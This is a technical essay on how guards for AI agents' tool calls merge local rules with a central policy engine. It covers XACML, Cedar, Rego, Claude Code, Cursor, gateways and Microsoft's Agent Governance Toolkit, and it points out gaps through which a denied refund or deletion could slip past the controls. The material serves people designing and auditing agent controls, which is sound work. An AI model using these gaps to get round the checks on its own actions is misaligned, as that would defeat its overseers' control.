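Treating a backend failure as silence is dangerous under the "strictest wins" rule, because a silent source has no effect on the result. If the backend failed while checking the $900 refund and the guard treated the failure as silence, only the local verdict would apply, and a supervisor could approve a payment that the company's policy denies. Treating every failure as a deny would be safer, but the audit log would then show denials that no policy had issued.

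The guard can sometimes determine the result even when a source fails. It merges its existing verdict with each verdict the failed source could have returned, and if the results are all the same, the failure makes no difference. The shop's backend can return only allow or deny. Under strictest wins, `delete_record` is denied in either case, because the local rules deny it. The $250 and $900 refunds would each need approval or be denied, so neither must go out unreviewed. The other two calls could each be allowed or denied.

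The same calculation shows when the guard can skip the backend. Under strictest wins, it can do so only for `delete_record`, since nothing is stricter than a deny. Under most lenient wins, it can do so only for the $50 refund, which the local rules already allow. With local rules first, it can do so for four of the five calls, all except `read_ticket`. This is an advantage of first match decides where the backend is slow or unreliable, but it means the guard doesn't apply the company's limit to the $900 refund.

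XACML applies similar reasoning inside the policy engine. It divides Indeterminate into three values, according to what the failed rule or policy could have returned:

- Indeterminate{D} could have been Deny but not Permit.
- Indeterminate{P} could have been Permit but not Deny.
- Indeterminate{DP} could have been either.

Suppose deny-overrides combines a Permit with a rule that failed to evaluate. If the failed rule could only have permitted, the result is still Permit. If it could have denied, the result is Indeterminate{DP}, because the answer might have been Deny. A definite Deny from any rule makes the result Deny, even if other rules failed. These details are easy to get wrong in prose. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson, who wrote a formal semantics for XACML 3.0, criticise standards written in English paragraphs for inviting misreading. OASIS makes the pseudo-code for each algorithm binding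 and the English description non-binding.

At the top level, the engine reduces the three values to a plain Indeterminate before returning its answer to the guard. A guard that merges this answer with its own verdict therefore has to allow for any verdict the backend could have returned.

The guard still has to do something when the result is neither Permit nor Deny, either because no rule applied or because evaluation failed. XACML defines three kinds of enforcement point. A deny-biased one refuses everything except a Permit, a permit-biased one allows everything except a Deny, and the standard leaves the behaviour of a "base" one undefined in both cases. None of these definitions distinguishes between the two cases, though a team may have good reason to. It might let an agent use a harmless tool that no rule mentions but still want the agent to stop when the policy engine is broken.

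### Denied by a rule or denied by default

The shop's backend denies the $900 refund by default. The merge rule could treat such a denial differently from an explicit prohibition if the guard could tell them apart.

With Cedar, the guard can recognise a default deny because the response has an empty list of determining policies. The guard also has to check the list of errors, because Cedar skips any policy that fails to evaluate. If the company had a forbid policy that tested a fraud score and the request lacked the score, Cedar would skip the policy. The response could then look like a default deny, or be an Allow if some permit policy matched. If a permit policy did match, XACML's deny-overrides would return Indeterminate instead.

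Cedar's documentation defends this choice with the example of an application that works well with 100 policies. If any error led to a denial, a mistake in the 101st could block every request. The documentation adds that applications can inspect the errors and decide differently. A cautious guard could read Cedar's answer like this:

| Decision | Determining policies | Errors | The guard's reading |
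|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | at least one | any | explicit deny |
| Deny | none | none | default deny |
| Deny | none | at least one | failed |
| Allow | at least one | none, or only in permit policies | allow |
| Allow | at least one | in a forbid policy | failed |

The shop's Rego policy would return `false` for a prohibition, just as it does by default, so the caller can't tell the two apart. To distinguish them, the policy would have to return more than a boolean, such as an object that includes the name of the rule.

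Should a local exception be able to override a default deny? Suppose that the guard treats a default deny from the backend as silence and keeps strictest wins. The $900 refund then goes to a supervisor, since require approval is the only verdict left, and the other four results stay the same. These are also the results of local first. The two merge rules would separate again if the company wrote an explicit prohibition:

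```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount > 500 };
```

Strictest wins would now deny the $900 refund, while local first would still send it for approval.

The case for local exceptions is that the company may never have thought about supervised refunds. It wrote its policy for automatic refunds, and the team has since added a human check that makes larger refunds safer. An explicit prohibition, by contrast, is at least evidence that someone considered the request and decided against it.

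But people who write policies for an engine that denies by default rely on that default. The company wrote its $500 ceiling as a condition on a permit policy, which is the natural way to write a limit in Cedar, and had no reason to add a forbid policy that wouldn't change Cedar's decision. The effect would be worse for new tools. If the team added a tool called `issue_voucher` with a local rule allowing it, no central policy would mention the tool and the agent could issue vouchers at once. Cedar's documentation also says default deny makes policies easier to read, because a reader has to understand only what each policy states, not what it leaves out. If local rules can fill the gaps, someone reading the central policy can no longer tell what the company's agents can't do.

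Bonatti and colleagues' overriding operator can limit the exception because it applies only to a stated set of requests. They distinguish exceptions to a permission from outright prohibitions, which they say are often confused. In one of their examples, library users who kept a book past its due date can't borrow it again unless the responsible librarian vouches for the loan. For the shop, P1 would be the central policy, P2 the refunds a supervisor has approved, and P3 the refunds of more than $500 and up to $1,000. A supervisor could then approve the $900 refund, but a local rule couldn't allow `issue_voucher` or a $5,000 refund.

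It seems best for a default deny to hold unless the people responsible for the central policy have said where local exceptions may apply.

### Order, grouping and added rules

All four merge rules use only the verdicts of the two sources. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi call this property independent composition. It lets a person predict the guard's decision on a call by querying each source separately, but it also limits what a merge can do. In their example, one rule lets students read a log and another lets non-students read it. If a request doesn't specify whether the person is a student, neither rule applies by itself, although together they cover everyone. Some policy languages based on first-order logic would combine the rules and permit the request. A guard that merged verdicts from two sources, each holding one of the rules, would get no verdict from either.

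The merge rules differ in how they respond to changes in the sources:

| Merge rule | Does swapping the sources matter? | Does grouping matter? | Can an added deny rule widen access? | Can a local approval rule weaken a backend's deny? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest wins | no | no | no | no |
| First match decides, local first | yes | no | no | yes |
| Backend alone | yes | no | no | no |
| Most lenient wins | no | no | no | yes |

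Swapping the two sources doesn't change the result under strictest wins or most lenient wins, because the maximum and minimum of two values don't depend on their order. It can change the result under the other two rules, as the $900 refund shows. With local rules first, the refund needs approval, but with the backend first it is denied. Backend alone also denies it, but would require approval if the two sources were swapped. A guard using either of these rules therefore needs its order documented and tested, since a change to a configuration file could reverse it.

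When the guard merges more than two verdicts, the grouping doesn't change the result under any of the four rules, as long as the sources stay in the same order. Suppose the payments department adds a third source. The guard could merge the local and payments verdicts first and then merge the result with the backend's, or it could merge the payments and backend verdicts first and then merge the local verdict with that result. Both groupings give the same maximum and the same minimum. Under either grouping, "first match decides" returns the first verdict that isn't silent, and "backend alone" returns the last source's verdict.

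The way the guard groups verdicts can change the result if it applies a default inside a group. Suppose neither the local rules nor the payments rules cover `read_ticket`, but the backend allows it. If the guard merges the local and payments verdicts first and defaults to deny, strictest wins refuses the call. If it merges the payments and backend verdicts first, it gets an allow, and merging in the local rules doesn't change that. The guard should therefore apply the default once, after the last merge. XACML has two algorithms that always produce a definite answer, deny-unless-permit and permit-unless-deny, and OASIS describes them as particularly useful at the top level of a policy.

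**Added deny rules.** In a list of local rules checked by priority, a new deny rule either changes nothing for a given call or turns the local verdict into a deny. A new forbid policy in Cedar has the same effect on the backend's verdict. It remains to check what each merge rule does when one of its inputs becomes deny:

- Strictest wins returns deny.
- Local first returns deny if the change was in the local rules, or if the local rules are silent. Otherwise the result stays the same.
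- Backend alone returns deny if the change was in the backend, and otherwise the result stays the same.
- Most lenient wins returns the other source's verdict, which is at least as strict as the previous minimum, or deny if the other source is silent.

None of these results is more lenient than before, so adding a deny rule can't widen access. The proof depends on how each source combines its own rules, and Rego doesn't guarantee this property in general. A Rego rule can test whether another rule holds, so an author could write an `allow` rule that applies only when some `deny` rule is true.

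Adding a deny rule can make the merged result less restrictive when evaluation fails. XACML's only-one-applicable algorithm expects exactly one policy to cover each request and returns Indeterminate if there are more. If one policy denies `delete_record` and an administrator adds a second that does the same, the result changes from Deny to Indeterminate, and a permit-biased enforcement point, which blocks only on Deny, allows the deletion. First-applicable has a similar weakness because it stops at the first error, so a faulty deny rule placed above a working one also turns a Deny into Indeterminate. Deny-overrides avoids both problems because any definite Deny decides the result.

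An added deny rule may also have no effect. Under local first, a new prohibition in the central policy does not affect calls that the local rules already decide. Under most lenient wins, a deny from one source counts only if the other source also denies the call or returns no verdict. Bonatti and colleagues describe the same limit in a hospital example, where the oncology department can revoke access to clinical trial data. They prove that the department's denials hold if no policy added by union covers the same data, and show that the guarantee fails without this condition.

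**Added approval rules.** Under local first, adding a rule that requires approval can widen access. Suppose the support team had started with no rules about refunds. No local rule would apply to the $900 refund, so the backend's deny would stand. If the team then adds its rule that refunds over $100 require approval, that rule takes precedence over the backend's deny, and a supervisor can approve the refund. Someone reviewing the change would see only a new safeguard. Most lenient wins has the same problem, because approval is more lenient than deny. Under strictest wins, the backend's deny still stands.

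Even a "strictest wins" merge does not preserve a denial that came from the guard's own default action. If neither source returns a verdict and the default is deny, adding a rule that requires approval replaces the default, so the call can now proceed if approved. Whoever adds the rule usually wants this, but it does expand what the agent can do.

Tschantz and Krishnamurthi study the opposite property, which they call monotonicity, where adding a policy never turns a grant into a refusal. Permit-overrides has this property, but deny-overrides doesn't. Monotonicity would be a defect in an agent's guard, since people add deny rules to turn grants into refusals. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi present their properties as descriptive and leave designers to decide which ones a language should have.

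A team can check a particular change instead of relying on the general proof. Bruns and Huth define a query that tests whether one policy is at most as permissive as another on every request, and they reduce it to a problem in propositional logic that software can solve. Comparing the merged policy before and after the approval rule in this way would expose the $900 refund. The check requires both versions in full, which is awkward when different departments maintain the sources. Gheorghiu (2026), in *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies*, looks for properties that a policy's structure guarantees, however its owners settle pending decisions or extend it later. Under strictest wins, for example, no change to the central policy can allow `delete_record` as long as the local rules deny it.

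## Guards in which the stricter verdict wins

Some guards number verdicts by strictness and keep the highest. Others run checks in sequence and let any of them stop a call. Either way, local rules can tighten the backend's decision but can't relax it, although several products don't fully guarantee this.

### Severity numbers in ai-tool-guard

ai-tool-guard gives deny a severity of 2, require approval 1 and allow 0. For each tool call, the library goes through these steps, according to ai-tool-guard's *Policy Engine*:

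1. It looks up the tool's risk level, which is "low" unless the developer has set one for the tool or a default for all tools.
2. It calls the backend and waits. The backend's verdict, reason and rule names go into a decision record.
3. It tests every local rule, whatever the backend answered, and takes the strictest verdict among those that match.
4. If the local verdict has a higher severity than the backend's, it replaces the verdict and reason in the record.

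For the $250 refund, the record starts at "allow" (0). The local rules return "require approval" (1), so the guard holds the refund for a supervisor. For the $900 refund, the record starts at "deny" (2). The local rules again return 1, which is less strict, so the refund stays denied.

If no local rule matches, the backend's verdict stands. If there is no backend either, the default action is allow. Removing the backend would therefore lift the $500 limit and also allow new tools, such as `issue_voucher`, that the central policy denies by default and no local rule mentions.

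Local rules have priorities, but these only set the order in which the library tests them, so a high-priority allow doesn't override a lower-priority deny. ai-tool-guard recommends "an explicit catch-all deny rule" for production, but a deny on `*` matches every call and would leave the agent unable to do anything. The `readOnlyPolicy` preset has the same problem. According to ai-tool-guard's *Policy*, the preset allows the listed read-only tools and denies everything else, using an allow at priority 10 and a deny on `*` at priority 0. Under the documented merge, the deny would also block the read-only tools. Either the preset doesn't work or the engine doesn't merge rules as documented, and a team can find out by testing one permitted read.

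A safer way to deny unknown tools is to have the backend deny them, as the shop's Rego policy does. Another is to use the `defaultPolicy` preset, which allows low-risk tools, requires approval for medium-risk ones and denies the rest. The developer must then raise the default risk level to "high", because otherwise the preset treats an unlabelled tool as low-risk and allows it.

The decision record combines the rule names from both sources but keeps only one verdict and one reason. For the $900 refund, an auditor would see OPA's reason next to the name of the local approval rule and would have to work out that the two sources disagreed. The backend can make the disagreement explicit by putting its own verdict in `attributes`, which the library copies into the record.

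An empty list of rule names means no rule matched and a default applied, according to ai-tool-guard's *decision records*. The default may come from the backend. In the library's permissions database example, the backend returns a deny with an empty list when it finds no entry for the user and tool.

### Several backends in one wrapper

ai-tool-guard accepts only one backend. If the payments department had its own policy service, the developer would have to write a composite backend that calls both services and merges their answers:

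```
const severity = { "allow": 0, "require-approval": 1, "deny": 2 };

const combined = {
  name: "company-and-payments",
  async evaluate(ctx) {
    const company = await companyBackend.evaluate(ctx);
    const payments = await paymentsBackend.evaluate(ctx);
    const stricter =
      severity[payments.verdict] > severity[company.verdict]
        ? payments : company;
    return {
      ...stricter,
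      matchedRules: [...company.matchedRules, ...payments.matchedRules],
    };
  },
};
```

The library can't check this merge. If the developer typed `<` instead of `>`, the merge would return the more lenient backend's verdict, and the guard would then apply the stricter of that verdict and the local rules' verdict. The composite therefore needs its own tests, including at least one call on which the two services disagree.

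A backend must return one of the three verdicts, even for a tool it has no rules for. The payments service might have rules only for refunds, but it still has to return a verdict for `read_ticket`. Because the strictest verdict wins, that verdict has to be allow. This does no harm as long as the company's backend denies any tool it has no rules for. If both services returned allow in such cases, neither would stop `issue_voucher`.

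### Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which runs shell commands, edits files and can call tools over MCP. Its permission rules deny a call, require a person to confirm it ("ask"), or allow it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, and stops at the first match, so the strictest matching rule wins. A narrower rule gets no preference, so a deny on all `aws` commands also blocks `aws s3 ls`, even if an allow rule names that command. Strictness also decides between settings files. A deny in a user's own settings blocks a project's allow, and neither user nor project settings can lift a deny that an administrator has set centrally.

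Claude Code can call an external backend through a hook, which is custom code that runs at a set point. The `PreToolUse` hook runs before a tool call, and Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists shell commands and HTTP endpoints among its possible types. The shop couldn't use OPA's data endpoint directly, because Claude Code's hook requests and responses use different JSON, but a small adapter could translate between the two formats.

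The hook's answer has these effects:

| Hook's answer | Effect |
|---|---|
| deny | Claude Code blocks the call |
| ask | Claude Code prompts the user, unless a deny rule blocks the call |
| allow | Claude Code skips the usual permission prompt, but still applies deny and ask rules |
| no decision | Claude Code continues with its normal permission checks |

A hook can also block a call by exiting with code 2, in which case Claude Code doesn't evaluate the permission rules at all. An allow from outside can replace Claude Code's default prompt, but it can't cancel an explicit deny or ask rule. Some default prompts remain even then, such as those for reading files from a network path.

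The shop could reproduce its policies in Claude Code if its tools came from an MCP server called `shop`. The permission rules would be:

```
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["mcp__shop__read_ticket", "mcp__shop__refund"],
    "deny": ["mcp__shop__delete_record"]
  }
}
```

The dollar limits have to go into hooks, because permission rules can match a parameter's value or a pattern but can't compare numbers. One hook would query the central policy, and another would return "ask" for refunds over $100. When hooks return different verdicts, Claude Code applies the strictest, in the order deny, defer, ask, allow. (Defer pauses an unattended run so that another program can collect an answer.) The $250 refund gets an allow and an ask, so a person has to confirm it. The $900 refund gets a deny and an ask, so Claude Code blocks it. The deny rule for `delete_record` removes the tool from the model's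 context.

If the team wrote an ask rule for `refund` instead, every refund would need confirmation, and no hook could exempt the $50 one. Allowing the tool in the rules and restricting it in a hook works better. Anthropic suggests this for shell commands, with a rule that allows them all and a hook that rejects a few.

A hook can also rewrite a tool's arguments. Claude Code then checks its permission rules against the new arguments, so a deny rule would still block a harmless command that a hook had changed into a forbidden one.

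The one large exception is a mod, a plugin whose functions run inside Claude Code and can answer after the hooks have run. If the machine has no centrally managed settings and the session doesn't use a Team or Enterprise login, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses or a hook has blocked. With either in place, the denial stands by default. A session running on an API key doesn't count as using the login, even if a login is stored on the machine. An unattended agent may well run on an API key, so a company that relies on deny rules for such an agent should install managed settings.

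### Cursor

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has similar hooks, along with allowlists of commands and MCP tools that may run without user approval. A hook that returns "deny" blocks the call, but other hook responses have been unreliable.

In the forum request *Support authoritative `allow`, `deny`, and `ask` verdicts from hooks*, ragnoroct complains that `allow` and `ask` from a `preToolUse` hook don't override the user's stored permissions. Cursor's staff confirmed in reply that only `deny` took effect. Cursor's *Hooks* still notes that `preToolUse` accepts `ask` but doesn't enforce it.

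Cursor has a separate hook for shell commands, and its documentation says the hook can return allow, deny or ask. The bug report *beforeShellExecution hook permissions (allow/ask) ignored* describes tests of it in version 2.1.36, from November 2025. When the command-line tool `gh` was not on the allowlist, Cursor prompted for `gh pr list` even though the hook returned allow. When `gh` was on the allowlist, Cursor ran `gh issue create` without prompting even though the hook returned ask. Deny worked in both cases. The behaviour improved after a restart, but a later poster in the thread called it "really flaky".

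Other threads give conflicting accounts of allow. A reply in *Hooks return ALLOW but MCP tool still requires manual approval* explains that hooks and the approval system for MCP tools are independent, so a hook's allow doesn't skip the prompt. A reply in *The cursor hooks did not execute as expected* is similar. *Hook return value "ask" has no practical effect* reports that allow did work for shell commands. All of these threads report that deny works and that ask has problems.

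Ignoring an outside allow only adds an extra prompt, and a strictest-wins guard would ignore it too if a local rule required approval. Ignoring an outside ask is more serious. If `refund` were on the allowlist and a hook returned ask for the $250 refund, the shop would pay it without review. The shop could take `refund` off the allowlist, but then a person would have to confirm the $50 refund as well. Or the hook could return deny for refunds over $100, which is safe, but staff would have to make those payments some other way.

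A user in ragnoroct's thread also reported that Cursor treats an empty reply, `{}`, as allow instead of falling back on the user's settings. This makes no difference if only deny has an effect. But the same users are asking Cursor to make allow authoritative. If Cursor did so and still treated `{}` as allow, a hook that returned `{}` because it had no rule about `delete_record` would approve the deletion. Until this is settled, a hook should always return an explicit verdict.

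Conflicts between hooks are another weak point. Cursor runs every matching hook from the enterprise, the team, the project and the user. It states that "higher-priority sources take precedence" when their responses conflict, with the enterprise first and the user last. Read literally, that rule would let an allow from the enterprise's hook override a deny from the project's hook, so a local hook couldn't tighten the enterprise's decision. Claude Code ranks the responses instead, whichever settings file the hook came from.

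### Gateways that check in sequence

A gateway often runs several checks in sequence. If each check can reject a call and none can excuse it from later checks, the call goes through only when all of them pass. This is the strictest-wins rule with two verdicts, allow and reject, so the order of the checks affects only which rejection people see. The gateway stops at the first rejection, so a developer who gets the rule behind it changed may find that a later check rejects the call too.

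**Google Cloud.** Google Cloud's *Authorization policy overview* gives the order for several products, including Agent Gateway, which is in preview:

1. A custom provider, which can be an external service, checks the request. If it rejects the request, the gateway stops there.
2. Deny policies come next, and a match is also final.
3. If any allow policies exist, at least one has to match.
4. A content check comes last and can still reject the request. It might look for prompt injection or leaks of sensitive data.

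An approval from the custom provider skips none of the later steps, and a matching allow policy doesn't skip the content check.

The custom provider in step 1 receives only the request's headers. The amount of a refund is in the body, so a policy engine there couldn't apply the shop's $500 limit. The engine would have to run as the content check, which receives the whole request. The gateway's configuration can also restrict which requests go to the custom provider. The provider's denial is final only for the requests it receives, and a mistake in that restriction would let other requests skip it without raising an error.

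Under step 3, a gateway with no allow policies lets through every call that the other checks accept. Adding the first allow policy, say for `read_ticket`, blocks every other tool. Deleting the last one lets through every call that the other checks accept again, which someone tidying up old permissions might not expect.

The built-in rules in agentgateway's *Authorization* come in three kinds. The gateway first rejects a request that matches any Deny rule, then one that fails any Require rule. If there are Allow rules, the request must also match at least one of them. A failed Require rule always rejects the request, so adding an Allow rule cannot override it.

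agentgateway recommends Require over Deny because a Deny rule can fail to match when the request lacks the fact it tests, whereas a Require rule then rejects the request. For the shop, a Require rule could demand that the tool isn't `refund` or that the amount is at most $500. A refund with no readable amount would fail it, whereas a Deny rule for amounts over $500 would let it pass.

The gateway can also check requests with an external service such as OPA. Over HTTP, any 2xx status code allows the request and any other denies it. agentgateway's *External authorization* doesn't state whether this check runs before or after the built-in rules. The order usually wouldn't matter, but the external service can also add headers to the request, and one of agentgateway's sample Require rules checks for the header `x-internal: true`. If the external service ran first and added that header, it could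 make the request satisfy the local rule. Attaching the external check to the destination instead of the route should prevent this, since the gateway evaluates its traffic rules before it selects the destination.

Caching can extend an external approval to calls that the service never checked. agentgateway can store the service's answers and reuse them for requests with the same key. In its example, the key consists of the request's method, path and authorisation header, and answers last five minutes. MCP calls from one agent normally share all three, so an allow for the $50 refund would also let the $900 one through until the stored answer expired. According to agentgateway, the key must include every property the service uses, which for the shop means the tool's name and the amount.

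Kube Agentic Networking controls agents' traffic in Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines. In the project's *External Authorization Quickstart*, a proof of concept, the gateway checks each call with the external authoriser first. If the authoriser allows the call, all Allow policies on the same target must allow it too. The external authoriser can inspect a tool's arguments, while the built-in policies match only tool names. The shop could therefore list its permitted tools in the gateway and leave the $500 limit to the external authoriser.

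Requiring every Allow policy to match is stricter than agentgateway's approach, in which one match is enough. Suppose the support team has a policy that allows `read_ticket` and the payments team adds one that allows `refund`. Under the stricter rule, each policy would block the other's tool, so the agent could use neither unless the two teams maintained a single list.

None of the three gateways has a "needs approval" verdict in these checks. The $250 refund either goes through or fails, so the team has to enforce its $100 rule somewhere else, such as in ai-tool-guard behind the gateway.

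### Who can make an exception

One-way tightening prevents the people closest to the work from loosening a rule when a case warrants it. If a customer's sofa arrives broken, the support team can't use the guard to allow a $900 refund that is otherwise forbidden, even with a supervisor's approval.

Wrong denials also add up when any one source can reject a call. Suppose five sources each wrongly reject 2% of legitimate calls. The agent loses 10% of its legitimate calls if the mistakes never overlap, and 2% if they overlap completely. The true figure would probably lie in between, and adding sources can raise it but cannot lower it.

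A user in the Cursor forum thread *beforeShellExecution hook permissions (allow/ask) ignored* had built an approval system behind a hook, but Cursor still asked for approval after a person had already approved the command. They proposed that a hook's allow should always run the command unless the user's own deny list forbids it. Users could then be stricter than company policy but not looser. This would remove the duplicate prompt, but it would also let the company's allow cancel a prompt that a user wanted. Claude Code's compromise seems better, because a hook can skip the default prompt but not one that a rule requires.

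The usual reply to the objection is that exceptions belong in the policy that issues the denial. ai-tool-guard takes this position: to relax a backend's decision, a team has to change the backend's policy. The shop's company could raise the limit for the support agent to $1,000 and rely on the team's local rule to hold large refunds for approval. But then the exception would depend on a rule in another file. If someone deleted the local rule, the agent could pay $900 with no review. It is safer to put the condition in the exception itself:

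```
verdict := "require-approval" if {
    input.tool == "refund"
    input.agent == "support-agent"
    input.args.amount > 500
    input.args.amount <= 1000
}
```

The function that connects the guard to OPA would have to send the agent's name and read `verdict` before falling back on `allow`. A supervisor could then approve the $900 refund, and no change to the local rules could remove the approval step.

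Claude Code applies the same principle to rules about files. A deny rule for `*.env` blocks every file whose name ends that way, and a following rule for `!sample.env` exempts that one file. The exemption works only against rules from the same source, so a project can't use one to cancel an administrator's deny. When Claude Code opens an unfamiliar project, it applies the project's deny and ask rules immediately, but waits for the user to trust the folder before applying the allow rules. One-way tightening therefore lets people accept restrictions from a source they haven't vetted.

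The reply is convincing only if the central policy's owners respond to requests. In the Kubernetes demonstration, a change to the external service's list of permitted repositories takes effect in a second or two, but getting another department to agree to the change may take weeks. A team under pressure might ask for a broad permission to avoid asking again, or route a tool around the guard. The company could reduce this pressure by keeping the $1,000 ceiling in its Rego policy and letting each team set its own lower limit in a data file that OPA loads. The exception would still be in the backend, where an auditor can find it, but the support team wouldn't need permission for every adjustment.

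For an agent that pays out money, one-way tightening is a reasonable default, because a wrongly refused refund is easier to correct than a wrongly paid one. Before adding a rule, a team can still check what it would block. The `simulate` function in ai-tool-guard runs a recorded series of tool calls through the policy without executing any tools. It returns the number allowed, denied and held for approval, and a list of the calls the policy would have stopped. If that list contains legitimate refunds, the team can correct its own rules or take the examples to whoever maintains the central policy.

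## Guards in which the first matching rule decides

The policy evaluator in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit doesn't compare verdicts. It consults its sources in a fixed order and stops at the first that gives an answer. Microsoft's draft specification of May 2026 sets out the order:

1. The evaluator sorts the local rules, which developers write in YAML files, by priority, with the highest number first.
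2. It tests them in that order. The first rule whose condition matches determines the decision, and the evaluator ignores the rest.
3. If no local rule matches, it queries the backends in the order in which the developer registered them. The first to return a result without an error determines the decision.
4. If there is still no decision, the evaluator applies the default action, which is allow unless a policy file sets a different one.

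A local rule can therefore loosen the central policy as well as tighten it, without the agreement of the people who maintain that policy. Microsoft's *Pluggable external policy backends via protocol interface* (2026), which records the decision to consult backends last, lists the clear order as a benefit. It doesn't discuss what should happen when a local rule allows a call that the backend would deny.

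### How a local rule shadows the backend

The shop's three local rules don't quite fit the toolkit's format, which gives each rule a single condition and has no action for approval. Suppose a developer adds the missing `require_approval` action and passes the tool's arguments to the evaluator under `args`. The rules could then look like this:

```
rules:
  - name: review-large-refund
    condition: {field: args.amount, operator: gt, value: 100}
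    action: require_approval      # not in Microsoft's format
    priority: 300
  - name: allow-refund
    condition: {field: tool_name, operator: eq, value: refund}
    action: allow
    priority: 200
  - name: no-delete
    condition: {field: tool_name, operator: eq, value: delete_record}
    action: deny
    priority: 100
```

The first rule doesn't have to name the tool, because only refunds have an amount and a condition on a missing field is false.

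The $900 refund matches `review-large-refund`, so the evaluator stops there and the guard holds the payment for a supervisor. OPA would have denied it, but the guard never sends OPA the request, so the local approval rule shadows the backend's deny. The supervisor gets no notice that the payment exceeds the company's limit. The audit entry names the local rule and includes the facts about the call, but an auditor would have to replay the call against OPA to discover the conflict.

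Without the added action, the closest substitute is audit, so the guard would pay the $900 immediately and record it for later review. The toolkit has a separate `require_human_approval` setting, but it applies to every tool, and when it is on, the default interceptor (code that checks each tool call before it runs) denies the call. *agentmesh*, the toolkit's Rust library, also uses the first matching rule, but its rules have a field for a minimum number of approvals.

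Suppose supervisors approve nearly every large refund, so the team changes the action of `review-large-refund` to allow. The guard then allows the $900 refund immediately, and it would also allow one for $5,000. The central policy hasn't changed and OPA is running normally, but only one of the five calls, `read_ticket`, reaches it. If the company monitors OPA's decision log for oversized refunds, it will find none and may conclude that its agents respect the limit.

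A rule meant only for logging can have the same effect. Microsoft's *Tutorial 01 — Policy Engine* includes a production policy, `strict`, that denies by default. Its lowest-priority rule, `audit_all_tool_calls`, matches any call that has a tool name and applies the audit action. Since audit permits the call and the first match decides, the default deny never applies to a tool call, and the evaluator never reaches a backend. The policy blocks code execution, shell access and calls that exceed its limits, but it would let the support agent run `delete_record`. A team that copies this policy should delete the audit rule, which is unnecessary because the specification already requires an audit entry for every decision.

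### A second backend that the evaluator rarely reaches

One backend can shadow another in the same way. Microsoft's *OPA/Rego & Cedar Policy Backends* recommends "Defense in Depth", with YAML rules for quick checks, OPA for complex logic and Cedar for access to individual resources. The sample Rego policy lets administrators do anything, allows web searches of fewer than 4,096 tokens, and sets `default allow = false`. The Cedar policy permits reading data and forbids writing to restricted resources.

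Because of the default, OPA answers every request with true or false, and the evaluator accepts either as a decision. It queries Cedar only if OPA returns an error. When no YAML rule matches, the sample policies therefore give these results:

| Request | OPA | What Cedar would answer | Evaluator's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst reads data | deny | allow | deny |
| An administrator writes to restricted data | allow | deny | allow |

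Cedar can't grant the access its policy permits or stop the access its policy forbids. Failing to stop forbidden access, as in the second row, is more serious because a second layer of defence is supposed to catch what the first lets through. A Rego policy with a default always matches, although a comment in another of the tutorial's examples describes Cedar as "consulted if OPA doesn't match either".

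Registering Cedar first shifts the problem to other users, because Cedar also returns a decision for every request. The analyst could then read data, but an administrator's web search would fail because the Cedar policy doesn't cover searches, and OPA's permission for it would have no effect.

Deleting the default line from the Rego policy doesn't clearly help either. OPA would then return no result when no rule applied, but `BackendDecision`, the toolkit's format for answers, has no way to report that. The evaluator moves on to the next backend only if the `error` field isn't empty. A developer could write a custom backend that reports "no applicable policy" as an error, but the evaluator would then treat that case the same way as a broken server. If every backend reported an error, the evaluator would fall through to the default action.

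To apply both layers to the same call, the developer can register one custom backend that queries both engines and denies the call if either engine denies it. As with the composite backend for ai-tool-guard, each engine must then allow the requests that its policies don't cover.

Kubernetes has a similar chain, but each authoriser can return "no opinion" as well as allow or deny. The API server, which receives every command to a cluster, can consult several authorisers in a configured order. The first allow or deny decides the request, while "no opinion" passes it to the next authoriser. If every authoriser returns "no opinion", the server refuses the request. The built-in authoriser for role-based access only grants permissions, so it returns "no opinion" when no grant applies. An external service connected through a webhook can do the same by replying with `allowed: false` and nothing else.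 To end the chain with a refusal, the service has to add `denied: true`.

Under the Kubernetes convention, OPA's default `false` would count as "no opinion", and the analyst could read data because Cedar permits it. The administrator could still write to restricted data, because OPA's allow would end the chain before Cedar's prohibition applied. An explicit "no opinion" lets several sources each grant access in their own area, but a prohibition still has to come before any allow it is meant to override. In the toolkit's example, the backend with the forbid policy would have to come first and abstain on everything else.

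### Priorities that don't reach the backend

Within the YAML files, a developer can make a deny outrank an allow by giving it a higher priority number. But `BackendDecision` has no priority field, and the evaluator queries the backend only if no local rule matches. Even a matching local allow with the lowest priority therefore takes precedence over any deny in OPA.

The company can copy its limit into a local rule:

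```
  - name: company-refund-ceiling
    condition: {field: args.amount, operator: gt, value: 500}
    action: deny
    priority: 1000
```

This works for the $900 refund, but someone now has to keep the limit the same in two places. Teams can also override the company's rule. Microsoft's tutorial on the policy engine loads rules from separate directories for global, team and agent policies, then sorts them into one list, so a team that gave its own allow rule a priority of 1001 would override the company's. The company could prevent this by reserving a range of priorities and checking team files against it before deployment.

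### "A deny from any source"

Microsoft summarises the draft specification's section on composing policies with the sentence "A deny from any source blocks the action." Taken literally, this contradicts the order of evaluation, because a local allow prevents OPA's deny from blocking the $900 refund.

The sentence before the clause refers to deny rules accumulating from several sources. A backend returns a verdict, not a rule, so the clause, read narrowly, doesn't cover backends. That reading avoids the contradiction for OPA but not for YAML files. If a global file denies a call at priority 10 and a team's file allows it at priority 50, both rules end up in the list, and the evaluator still allows the call.

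The clause does describe how the toolkit's interceptors work. A developer can chain several around a tool call, and the call goes ahead only if all of them allow it. If the shop put its OPA query in a separate interceptor instead of registering OPA as a backend, a deny from OPA would block the call even if the YAML rules allowed it. That would give the shop the strictest-wins rule without changing the evaluator.

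It is safest to assume that the evaluator itself follows the first matching rule. The specification's conformance requirements include first-match evaluation but omit the section on composition, and the decision record and tutorials describe the same order.

### The four conflict strategies

The specification defines four strategies for choosing between competing decisions. Suppose the local rules allow the $900 refund with priority 200 and the central policy denies it. Each decision also needs a scope, which says how widely the policy applies. If the central deny has priority 0 and global scope, and the local allow has agent scope, the strategies give these results:

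| Strategy | How it chooses | $900 refund |
|---|---|---|
| `DENY_OVERRIDES` | any deny wins | deny |
| `ALLOW_OVERRIDES` | any allow wins | allow |
| `PRIORITY_FIRST_MATCH`, the default | the highest priority wins | allow |
| `MOST_SPECIFIC_WINS` | the narrowest scope wins, then the highest priority | allow |

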